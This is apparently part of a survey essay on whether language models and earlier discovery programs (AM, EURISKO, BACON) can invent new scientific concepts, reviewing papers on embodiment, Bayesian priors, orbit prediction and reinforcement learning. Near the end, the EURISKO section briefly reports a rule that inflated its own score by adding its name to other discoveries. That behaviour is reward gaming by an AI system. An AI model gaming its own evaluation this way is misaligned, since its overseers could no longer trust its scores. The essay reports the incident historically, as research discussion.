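In an August 2026 reply to Zahavy, Yong Zheng-Xin objected that one theory's axioms can be consequences of another theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes his example, which is Richard Feynman's route to general relativity. Feynman started with special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle called the graviton carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction. This shows that it is possible to reach the equations without imagining a falling person. But quantum field theory did not exist in 1907, and Feynman knew which equations he was looking for.

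Nordström is a better test because he was working on gravity at the same time as Einstein. He described gravity by a single number at each point in spacetime. By 1913, partly through discussions with Einstein, he had a consistent theory in which all bodies fall alike. The following year Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it could be restated as a theory of curved spacetime. Nordström had therefore reached a version of the idea that gravity is curved spacetime without setting out to. His theory was wrong, since it predicted that gravity does not bend light and that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly backwards.

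Deduction also helped Einstein reach the equivalence principle. By his 1933 account, he first tried to fit gravity into special relativity in the most obvious way. His calculations implied that a body's downward acceleration would depend on its sideways speed and its internal energy, so a spinning top would fall differently from one at rest. Einstein distrusted this result and started instead from the assumption that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. The calculations showed him which assumptions conflicted, but his choice between them was not logically necessary, because Nordström later managed to fit gravity into special relativity.

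Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly have derived general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. He also thinks current systems could in theory find mistakes like the one in 1913 by trying different subsets of the assumptions. He lists seven requirements that guided Einstein, including the equivalence principle, the recovery of Newton's law in weak fields, and the idea that gravitational energy is itself a source of gravity. So the dispute is only about where such a list comes from.

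### Which abductions can models make?

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that models can pick the most likely explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. His paper describes the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids, as tests of abductive reasoning. He thinks models can't do the kind of abduction that involves inventing a cause nobody has yet put into words.

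Even ordinary abduction is hard for models in some settings. Balani and Panda cite a test by Yunxin Sun and Abulhair Saparov, in which models found good, simple hypotheses in simple artificial worlds but did much worse as the worlds became more complex. This decline looks more like a limit on search than a complete inability. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) also notes that the supposed limit is still debated, because laboratories have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist system generated. But a confirmed hypothesis may use only existing concepts, so these results don't show whether a model could have invented general relativity.

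One worry is that language models always fall back on the most typical answer. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tests this with abstract puzzles. In the simplest one, a hidden set lies between two known sets that have one element each, and the obvious guess is that it has one too. But the puzzle also requires an operation on the hidden set that changes something, leaves one particular element alone, and undoes itself when repeated. The hidden set therefore needs at least three elements, one that stays put and two that swap places.

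Without the extra requirements, three of the fourteen models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials on the main set of puzzles. With those requirements, they gave the correct answer in 159 of 162. So these models can abandon a default answer and construct something that the data did not contain. But as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the puzzles specified the requirements and the form of the answer. Solving them is similar to working from Einstein's seven requirements, which Zahavy already thinks a model could do.

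### Did the idea need a body?

The evidence for bodily imagination comes mainly from Einstein's own recollections. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark, in a letter from the 1940s, that words did not seem to play any role in his thinking. In the same letter, Einstein described the elements of his thought as visual and sometimes muscular. This fits Zahavy's account, but Einstein was describing his thinking in general, more than thirty years after he imagined the falling man.

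Zahavy also quotes Einstein's description of the "happiest thought" of his life, from a manuscript of about 1920, but the quotation leaves out Einstein's comparison of gravity to the electric field that a moving magnet produces, the example that opened his 1905 paper. An observer who sees the magnet move finds an electric field around it, while an observer moving with the magnet finds none. Einstein realised that a gravitational field could likewise exist for one observer and not for another, such as someone in free fall. This is an analogy of the kind Gentner described, and its source was a published paper on electromagnetism.

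Part of the lift argument had been in print for more than two centuries. Newton proved in the *Principia* that bodies sharing the same acceleration in the same direction move among themselves as if they were not accelerating. Einstein's new step was to extend this from moving bodies to all of physics, including light. If a light ray crosses a lift that is accelerating upwards, its path curves downwards relative to the walls because the lift speeds up during the crossing. If acceleration and gravity are equivalent, gravity must bend light too.

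No one could have learned by feel that light bends in an accelerating lift. If the lift is three metres wide and accelerates at the rate objects fall on Earth, light crosses it in ten billionths of a second and drops by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. Abraham and Nordström also knew what falling felt like, so having a body can't explain why Einstein made this step and they did not. The thought experiment can be stated in a few sentences, so a model can at least reason about it from text, though this doesn't show that a model would think of it unprompted.

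Balani and Panda use Planck's quantum as a counterexample, correctly noting that Planck needed no imagined bodily experience. But their history is unreliable. Planck began by fitting a formula to new measurements, whereas they say that he had no data pointing towards his new idea and was reacting to the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the classical prediction that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. His use of measurements makes the case even less like Einstein's falling man.

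Balani and Panda also argue that a system can produce a new axiom only if its mistakes carry a physical penalty that grows with the size of the error. In a single step, a language model uses the same energy to produce a wrong word as a right one. But an agent that keeps working until a proof checker accepts its answer uses more energy the longer it stays wrong. Nobody measured how much energy Planck's mistakes used, and Balani and Panda did not test whether such a penalty improves hypotheses.

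Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that a good diagram can play the role that Zahavy assigns to the body. Scientists in different fields often draw the same mathematical structure in similar ways, so a system that compares drawings may find a connection that is hard to see because the fields use different vocabularies. Farmer uses the term "identity abduction" for the inference that two separately developed structures are, hypothetically, really the same. Einstein's claim about gravity and acceleration could be seen as an inference of this kind.

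Farmer's evidence is one episode from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 received a figure about the permanent distortion that gravitational waves leave behind, and was told to search the web for similar-looking images and use their sources to improve the theory. It found that astronomers draw maps of weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy images by matter in front of them, in the same style. It proposed that the two fields use equivalent mathematics, and the calculations agreed up to a constant factor.

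If the result holds up, a model without a body found a connection it was not prompted to find. But no independent group has replicated the result, and a person suggested the search strategy. Both structures already existed, so the model connected two concepts rather than inventing a new one. Farmer does not claim general creativity and does not expect the method to produce new mechanisms or causal hypotheses.

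Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics the simulation would take place in "the abstract landscape of formal systems". If abduction in mathematics needs no body, Zahavy has to explain why abduction in physics does. It is not enough that physics is about the material world, because its theories include mathematical structures that nobody can feel.

He also suggests that inventors need strong beliefs about how the world should be, such as Kepler's conviction that the Sun belongs at the centre. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, also stresses conviction, arguing that Einstein could not accept a universe with separate rules for gravity and electromagnetism. Conviction explains the history better than bodily feeling does, because it explains why Einstein kept going for eight years with so little data. But it isn't a guide to truth. Einstein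 hoped to make all motion relative, and Norton and other philosophers of physics have argued that the finished theory doesn't do this.

### World models as a proposed remedy

A world model is a system that learns to predict how an environment changes. Zahavy proposes interactive world models as a way to give AI the experience it lacks. He distinguishes them from video generators such as Google's Veo, which in his view show apples falling only because apples usually fall in the training videos. DeepMind's Genie generates a world and lets an agent act inside it. Zahavy hopes that future versions, built on consistent physics, will let an agent cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

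This could help an agent notice that objects float in a falling lift. It might also suggest experiments the agent would not have thought of from text alone. But a simulation can only show the physics that its training data or its programmers put into it. Ordinary video doesn't visibly show gravity bending light, and in a simulator built on Newton's laws, light would travel in straight lines unless somebody programmed it otherwise. Einstein's imagination had the same limitation. He could not observe in his head whether the equivalence applied to light, so he had to decide that it did.

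*LLMs can’t jump* identifies turning a simulation into formal axioms as the critical bottleneck. Better world models would supply only the simulation, and research agents can already write physics simulations in code. If the lack of a simulator were the main obstacle, giving an agent one should clearly improve its performance on problems that call for new assumptions.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

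Researchers could test this directly by giving the same agent such problems with and without an interactive simulator. If bodily simulation is what the agent lacks, it should propose the right assumptions much more often with the simulator. Farmer has proposed a benchmark of 30 scientific figures that includes a related comparison, in which visual or textual information is removed. As of August 2026, Farmer had published no results from it.

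To see what makes the problem difficult, another experiment could give an agent all seven of Einstein's requirements and then remove them one at a time. For example, researchers could remove the equivalence principle but keep the fact that all bodies fall alike. If the agent then proposed the principle and used it to derive the bending of light, it would have made the step that Zahavy considers impossible. If it failed only when several requirements were missing, the problem would look more like a difficult search.

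Today's leading models were trained on many accounts of relativity, so the test needs a model that was not. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that a model trained only on pre-1900 text mostly failed, even when its developer gave it the lift thought experiment. Alternatively, researchers could invent a universe in which two apparently different quantities are always equal, and give a leading model that universe's textbooks and experimental records. The explanation would not be in the model's training data, and the researchers would know which new assumption explains why the quantities are equal.

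## Arguments from learning by predicting human text

Zahavy attributes the supposed limit on language models to their lack of a body. Other critics attribute it to the training text, or to training that rewards a model for matching that text. These other critics' arguments apply to mathematics and biology as much as to physics, and they would still apply if models had a better simulator.

### A map learned from known data

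Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that a language model compresses its training text into a kind of map, and that it can reach any point on this map but can't create a new one. On this view, a model trained on the physics of 1900 might work out many consequences of that physics without discovering relativity.

This picture is based on a series of papers on transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks where the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly, and the networks' predictions came very close to those probabilities. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), traces this behaviour to the ordinary prediction loss.

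If a language model follows Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The argument for a limit is that the model cannot represent a hypothesis that uses a truly new concept, so the hypothesis has a prior of zero and no prompt or experiment can lead the model to it. This is close to Fodor's argument restated in probabilities, and it would apply equally to a person who reasoned by Bayes' rule.

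The best reply is that the prior is tiny but not zero. The last layer of a language model gives every token some probability, so every possible sentence has some probability, including the first statement of general relativity. Developers often exclude the least likely tokens when they run a model. The common "top-p" setting of 0.95, for example, limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. But anyone running the model can turn that setting off.

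Misra could answer that the map contains the words but not the idea. That may be true of a sentence the model produces by luck and can't use. But a model can also write down a definition and then use it, as with the two lines that introduce multiplication. The transformer experiments can't settle this question, because researchers can calculate exact probabilities only when they have fixed all the possible hypotheses in advance, which leaves no room for a new one.

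### Beliefs that go against the data

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that human thinking differs from prediction because a person with a causal theory can act on a belief that existing data don't support, by designing experiments that produce new data. They call this mismatch between belief and data a data–belief asymmetry, and they illustrate it with the history of heavier-than-air flight. In the 1890s Lord Kelvin and other eminent scientists dismissed the idea, and the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash. By their account, an AI system that predicts from past data would have reached the same conclusion as Kelvin.

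The Wright brothers' work fits the part about experiments well. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. So they built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wings and made their own tables, and they flew in December 1903.

The claim that the Wright brothers believed against the data is weaker. Birds fly despite being heavier than air, and Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before his fatal one. Wilbur Wright began in 1899 by asking the Smithsonian Institution for everything in print on the subject. The evidence favoured flight if one counted birds and gliders, but not if one counted failed powered machines.

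Another problem for the argument is that a model can predict what people write without adopting the majority's view. To predict the writings of both Kelvin and Lilienthal, a model has to represent both positions, and a researcher can ask it to work from either one. A research agent with access to a laboratory could then test the unpopular one. Learning to predict text therefore affects which hypothesis a model favours by default, but the model can still examine others.

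Felin and Holweg's argument is stronger as a claim about persistence. Someone has to pick one unpopular belief out of thousands and spend years on it, and the prediction loss doesn't train a model to do that. But flight is an odd example in a debate about new concepts, because neither the aeroplane nor the helicopter required one.

### What experts never write down

In a 2014 study, gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored one "fringe" paper in their field. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, use this case to argue that scientists decide which papers to read largely through tacit knowledge, which they pick up by talking to one another in small, closed groups. New scientific knowledge typically starts out in conversations within such groups. Language models learn from written text, so they are least reliable about the early stage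 of a science, when its concepts are still forming.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, makes a similar point about training scientists. A doctoral supervisor passes on a sense of which questions are worth asking and when to trust a result, and Jeannot thinks nobody can fully write this down.

History gives the argument some support. Lavoisier heard about Priestley's gas in conversation, and co-discoverers had usually shared more than books. Einstein, however, worked out special relativity while employed at a patent office, with friends to talk to but little contact with leading physicists. The gravitational-wave case is also about deciding which papers to ignore, a skill that helps a scientist choose among ideas but may matter less for coming up with them.

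Collins and Thorne also discuss the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In 2023 ChatGPT failed Colin Fraser's variant of this puzzle, but about a year later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to what people had written about the variant in the meantime, or to manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. They then wrote a new variant, on which a panel of models and a panel of people gave starkly different answers, and predicted that the models would soon catch up in the same way.

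This explanation is hard to test because, under it, a model's failure is evidence of poor reasoning and a later success is evidence that people had supplied the answer. A fairer test uses puzzles that nobody has discussed. Shi and colleagues used abstract puzzles of this kind, and three models gave up the obvious answer in nearly every trial when the extra requirements ruled it out.

The lack of access to experts' conversations may also be temporary. Laboratories could record meetings, and researchers now use chat programs for much of what they once discussed in corridors. A team of agents that shares notes has its own working conversation, although the agents would still have to learn which of their colleagues' results to trust.

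### Good students

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that AI companies are building "very obedient students, not revolutionaries". He draws on his own experience as a straight-A student who became, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. Wolf argues that breakthroughs come from people who question what they have been taught, as Copernicus did. Training rewards a model for agreeing with what people already wrote, and benchmarks test it on questions whose answers people already know, so more training of this kind should produce a better student. In a 2025 interview with Fortune, Wolf added that models predict the most likely thing, while a great discovery is usually the most interesting one.

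Wolf applies the same standard to AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert players in a 2016 match. The move was brilliant, but it was made within the existing rules of Go, and he thinks the equivalent of an Einstein-level advance would be inventing the game.

CRISPR, one of the essay's main examples, is less suitable than it seems. Researchers first noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but demonstrated their role in bacterial immunity only in 2007. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their paper on using CRISPR to edit genes five years later, so they were quick to see a use for a recent finding. Wolf says instead that biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that the two scientists realised 25 years later that it could edit genes. Their method was very important, but "gene" and "editing" were old concepts.

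The argument also fails to distinguish learning to predict text from later fine-tuning. A model's deference comes largely from fine-tuning on human preferences, and developers could reward disagreement instead. Learning to predict text favours agreement less strongly, because the training text includes Copernicus and later scientists who argued that the textbooks were wrong. For example, the most likely continuation of "suppose everyone is mistaken about this" is something other than a defence of the consensus.

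In May 2026, as Jeannot describes, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture of Paul Erdős by using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. Wolf's claim that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is therefore out of date. Wolf's argument about questions is stronger. It is easy to make a model contradict textbooks, but nearly all the contradictions will be wrong, and current training gives a model little practice in picking the few worth pursuing.

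### A model that predicted orbits without learning gravity

Misra, Felin and Holweg, and Wolf assume that learning to predict is different from learning to explain. Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied this assumption using planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force. The experiment tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn Newton's law.

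The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, using Newton's laws. They wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations of the positions of its planets and sun. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token.

The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems very accurately. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

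Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by looking at how it generalised from a little new information. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine everything that follows. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of some simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. A network that organised its knowledge by Newtonian state should give similar outputs for systems in similar states. This one often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

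A second test asked about force directly. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the correct forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, such as

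F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five left out distance. As a control, the researchers gave a very simple method the true states instead of the orbits. The search program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the data and the program were good enough to recover it.

A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network couldn't have learned that mass from the orbit. The design mostly keeps this from making the test unfair. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that each planet's mass dropped out. In the search for formulas, they included two known forces from every system, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained another network on ten million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses do affect the visible motion.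 That network did no better, and its formula made force fall off exponentially with distance.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But their five samples were drawn at random from a single test set, so they didn't differ systematically. A formula-finding program also always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule. The results are therefore strong evidence that the transformer had no usable law of gravity, but weaker evidence that it had several.

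A similar test on the board game Othello suggests why prediction fell short. The researchers trained a network to predict legal moves and then tested whether it could reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board had the same legal moves as the right one. The prediction loss rewards a network only for distinctions that change the next token, so it doesn't reward telling apart two boards with the same legal moves.

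### Making a network learn force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found how to change this result in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first identified the 7,000 bins as a problem. The network starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The original network learned this only roughly, and it couldn't have calculated a force without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

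When their network could see 100 past positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler did, and still didn't rely on force. The researchers could read the ellipse's size and shape almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, but could read the force less accurately. When the network could see only two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately.

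The mathematics explains the change. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. A network that sees only two positions has both of these terms, and the one thing it still has to work out is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It can't fit an ellipse through two points, so it has to calculate something equivalent to force.

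This shows that prediction can lead a network to a physical concept when the task is hard without it. But the network that saw 100 positions made more accurate predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues chose to show the network two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. The concept was implicit, and they found it because they knew what to look for. They didn't repeat the original test of whether the network could apply force to new tasks.

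### What orbits can show about general models

Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading general models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet, with numbers for ten of them, and had to predict the other 440 numbers. The numbers were the strength of the gravitational force at each position, but the prompt didn't mention this. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and none of the models' answers followed Newton's law. Anyone who guessed what the numbers were could have calculated the rest from a single known value, because only the planet's distance from its star changes within a system.

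Newton's law appeared many times in these models' training data, so they failed because they did not recognise that a concept they already had would help. This is a real weakness, but the test was small, and the models are now more than a year old.

The orbit network is a poor stand-in for a research agent in other ways. It was trained only on orbits, while Newton also knew about falling bodies, pendulums and tides, and his central claim was that one law covered both the Moon and objects on Earth. A network that only predicts orbits gains nothing from such a law. It also had no tools and no language for stating hypotheses, whereas a research agent can write a formula-finding program like the one Vafa and colleagues used and run it on the data. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee an explanatory concept, but it doesn't rule out that a system trained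 by prediction could go on to find one by other means.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The most important of those other methods is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which reinforces correct answers whether or not they resemble human writing. If this training only makes a model better at what it could already do, the limits of learning by prediction still apply.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* is the main source for this pessimistic view. It found that base models overtook their versions trained with reinforcement learning when both had many attempts. On one benchmark, the larger base model tested was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics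 questions, and found valid reasoning for 24. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand what it could solve, so the network itself was not the limit.

Later results complicate the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, making its likely solutions likelier. Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening by sampling whole solutions from a base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that a solution twice as likely as another appeared sixteen times as often. On a set of easier problems, this raised the success rate from 71% to 73%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84%. On the 2024 competition problems, it didn't help at all, while reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate. The sampling method worked poorly on long solutions, so a better one might help more. Still, reinforcement learning seems to change which solutions are likely,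 not just sharpen the existing probabilities.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a new skill in a fully controlled setting. They taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, one at a time, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that required combining two operations. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including longer ones, and transferred the ability to a different task. Training on the same data with next-token prediction had none of these effects. In a blog post about the work, they argue that base models given many attempts catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning only on tasks the base models could already do fairly well.

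*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations from two parts to five, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without them, the model learned nothing, even though it could do each part on its own.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a convincing way to reconcile these findings. The experiments use two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, so applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that mixed them in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, two of the three still scored zero, while the third went from 0% to 48% on single attempts. Before this training, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training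 problems at least once, and these few accidental successes were enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

Examples could also supply the first successes. After seeing 100 worked mixtures, one of the models that had been stuck at zero got 6% right, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. Models that learned G only from mixtures could use it correctly inside a longer solution but almost always failed when asked to do G alone.

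A teacher can help a model get its first success on a problem it always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that, in each of three rounds, gives a model worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability and then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it slightly. But the inventor of a concept has no teacher to provide worked solutions.

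Another answer is to give partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a model puzzles adapted from a computer game about sorting robots, to be solved in a programming language they had made up. In 128 attempts, the base model solved none of them. Training that rewarded only complete solutions didn't help. The researchers instead began by rewarding the model for the share of test cases that each program passed, and switched to the strict reward once the model had improved a little. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

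This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model to produce answers that its base model would not produce in a realistic number of attempts. It worked because the test cases showed when wrong answers were getting closer to a correct one, like the bell in Rule and Piantadosi's word-processor example.

Sun and colleagues also tested models on Boden's three kinds of creativity, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. The trained models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations, but badly on problems labelled transformative. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark in mathematics, likewise found accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. But the bouncing-ball problems were less transformative than their label suggests. In one example, the starting conditions made a ball bounce straight up and down forever. Noticing this makes the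 problem easier but breaks no rule of the kind that Boden had in mind. The small models' failure to make such a modest change of approach is therefore weak evidence about when larger models might form a new concept.

### Keeping what passes a check

Critics who say that models can only produce likely text overlook what happens when a check follows the sampling. Let p(y) be the probability that a model writes the output y, and let V(y) be 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. If the system keeps only the outputs that pass, their probabilities become

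q(y) = p(y)V(y) / Σ p(y′)V(y′),

where the sum covers all possible outputs. Suppose a theorem has only one kind of proof within the model's reach, and the model writes it once in 100,000 attempts. The proof checker rejects the other 99,999, so everything the system keeps is something that its training text made very improbable.

Training on successful attempts lets a model build on what it has already found. If a proof needs three unusual ideas, and the model tries each one once in a thousand attempts, finding all three together would take about a billion attempts. If each idea can be checked separately, and the model keeps what it has found, about 3,000 attempts are enough. A system can therefore move a long way from human writing without making one very unlikely leap. AlphaZero learned Go and chess without human games, and its check was the rules of each game, which determine who has won.

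Scientific concepts rarely come with a check like this. A proof checker would accept pointless definitions as well as good ones, so training would reward a good definition only if it made a proof easier to find. The colouring of the chessboard would be rewarded for this reason. The concept of a graph would get no larger a reward for solving the Königsberg bridges problem, although most of its value lay in problems that nobody had yet posed.

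Some concepts allow a more direct test. A program could score a proposed quantity by how many measurements it predicts and how few it needs to predict them. Mass would score very well, as it did with the table of acceleration ratios. This kind of test suits quantities that summarise a table of numbers, but it would have helped little with natural selection in 1838, when there was no such table.

Even a good test can fail to rule out a bad concept. Lavoisier's balance provided excellent evidence for oxygen, but it couldn't provide evidence against caloric, a supposed heat fluid that chemists kept using as a concept for decades, because caloric was thought to weigh nothing.

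## Concepts formed by machines without human text

Systems that don't learn from human text should be free of any limits it places on language models. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s, and some formed concepts that nobody had given them. But people chose each system's starting vocabulary, operations and scoring method, so the credit a system deserves depends on how much of the concept those choices already contained.

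### AM and the prime numbers

Lenat (1976) described AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics without a particular problem to solve. Lenat gave it 115 simple concepts about sets and lists, such as equality and union, and 242 rules of thumb. AM stored each concept as a form with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples and worth, most of which started empty. The rules proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and attached reasons to them. AM scored each task by its reasons and the worth of the concepts involved, and always did the highest-scoring task next.

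It reached prime numbers in seven steps:

1. AM tested pairs of lists for equality and found very few equal pairs. One rule recommends loosening any concept that has very few examples.
2. AM's definition of equality was a short program in the language Lisp. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. Deleting the condition about first items leaves a test of whether two lists have the same length.
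3. Another rule looks for a standard form that makes all lists of the same length identical. Replacing every item with the symbol T does this, so any list of three things becomes (T T T). Lenat named these lists "numbers".
4. Operations on lists now gave operations on numbers. AM reached multiplication in four different ways, and this coincidence raised multiplication's score.
5. A rule recommends reversing any interesting operation. Reversing multiplication led to the divisors of a number.
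6. A rule recommends looking at extreme cases, so AM searched for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor (the number 1) and 24 with exactly two.
7. The numbers with three divisors all turned out to be squares, and their square roots all had two divisors. This raised the score of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600, and the user typed in the name "primes".

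AM then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also proposed studying numbers with unusually many divisors. This idea was new to Lenat, but the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers decades earlier.

Lenat collected his rules by asking what general habits could have led to known discoveries, including the primes. This partly explains why the rules led AM back to familiar mathematics. But he didn't write a separate rule for each discovery, and AM was almost as productive when he added about two dozen concepts from geometry.

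Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that the program AM, despite its impressive performance, used "somewhat obscure" techniques that made it a poor foundation for further research. The code contained only about 150 rules, some of them large blocks that covered several rules in the thesis, so readers couldn't easily tell how much of a discovery came from general rules. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

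The step from lists to numbers is especially doubtful. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) points out that AM used the rule behind it only once. The rule could handle only a few simple ways for lists to differ, and it couldn't do anything further with the lists of Ts it produced. Lenat supplied the idea that (T T T) stands for every collection of three things when he named these lists "numbers".

### Why AM stalled

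AM's results got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It defined raising to a power, found no obvious properties of the operation, and stopped exploring it. It isolated the numbers that have no whole-number square root but never came close to fractions, let alone irrational numbers. Lenat explained in his thesis that AM had trouble forming new rules of thumb to suit its new concepts. Such rules are often "compiled hindsight", which AM lacked in a field it had just entered.

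In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown later attributed part of AM's apparent insight to Lisp, the language in which its concepts were defined. Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp definition often produces another meaningful concept, as it did with equality and length. AM's later concepts had longer definitions built from the original concepts, and small changes to these definitions mostly produced nonsense.

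This explanation is more convincing than the first because it accounts for both AM's early success and its later failure. It also shows that a system can't keep inventing concepts just by making small changes to expressions in a fixed language. The language has to grow so that a small change can again produce the next good concept.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated its rules of thumb as concepts, so it could modify them too. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* describes its use on eight kinds of task. Its best-known success was designing a fleet for a tournament of the war game Traveller. According to the journalist George Johnson, most of its opponents surrendered within minutes. Simulated battles showed which designs worked, but Lenat also guided the search and credited himself with about 60% of the win. EURISKO's internal scores were less reliable than the battles. One of its rules gained a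 very high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable ideas.

### BACON's hidden properties

From the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed the BACON programs, which searched tables of measurements for laws. BACON divided one quantity by another if they rose together, and multiplied them if one rose as the other fell. If the result was constant, it recorded a law. Repeating these steps on the planets' distances from the Sun, D, and the lengths of their years, P, leads to Kepler's third law, which is that D³/P² is the same for every planet.

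This method fails when something important has a label but no number. Suppose a physicist connects each of three wires to each of two batteries and measures the current:

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Battery B | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The choice of wire affects the current, but a formula can't multiply or divide by "wire X". A version called BACON.4 solved this by giving the wires a hidden property and using their currents with battery A (2, 3 and 5) as its values. These values explain nothing about battery A, since dividing its currents by them always gives 1. But dividing battery B's currents by the same values gives 2 for all three wires, which didn't have to happen. BACON.4 could then treat that 2 as a property of battery B. Physicists call the wires' property conductance and the batteries' property voltage.

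As with mass, the definition is useful only because a law holds. With ten wires and ten batteries, 19 well-chosen measurements are enough to predict all 100 currents. The program found specific heat and refractive index in a similar way.

BACON's hidden properties are better evidence of concept formation than AM's numbers, because it is clear how the program got from the table to the new quantity. But the researchers had already chosen to measure current, treat wires and batteries as separate kinds of object, and leave out irrelevant measurements. Historical scientists had to make those decisions themselves, often while disagreeing about what they were measuring.

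### Naming the parts that recur

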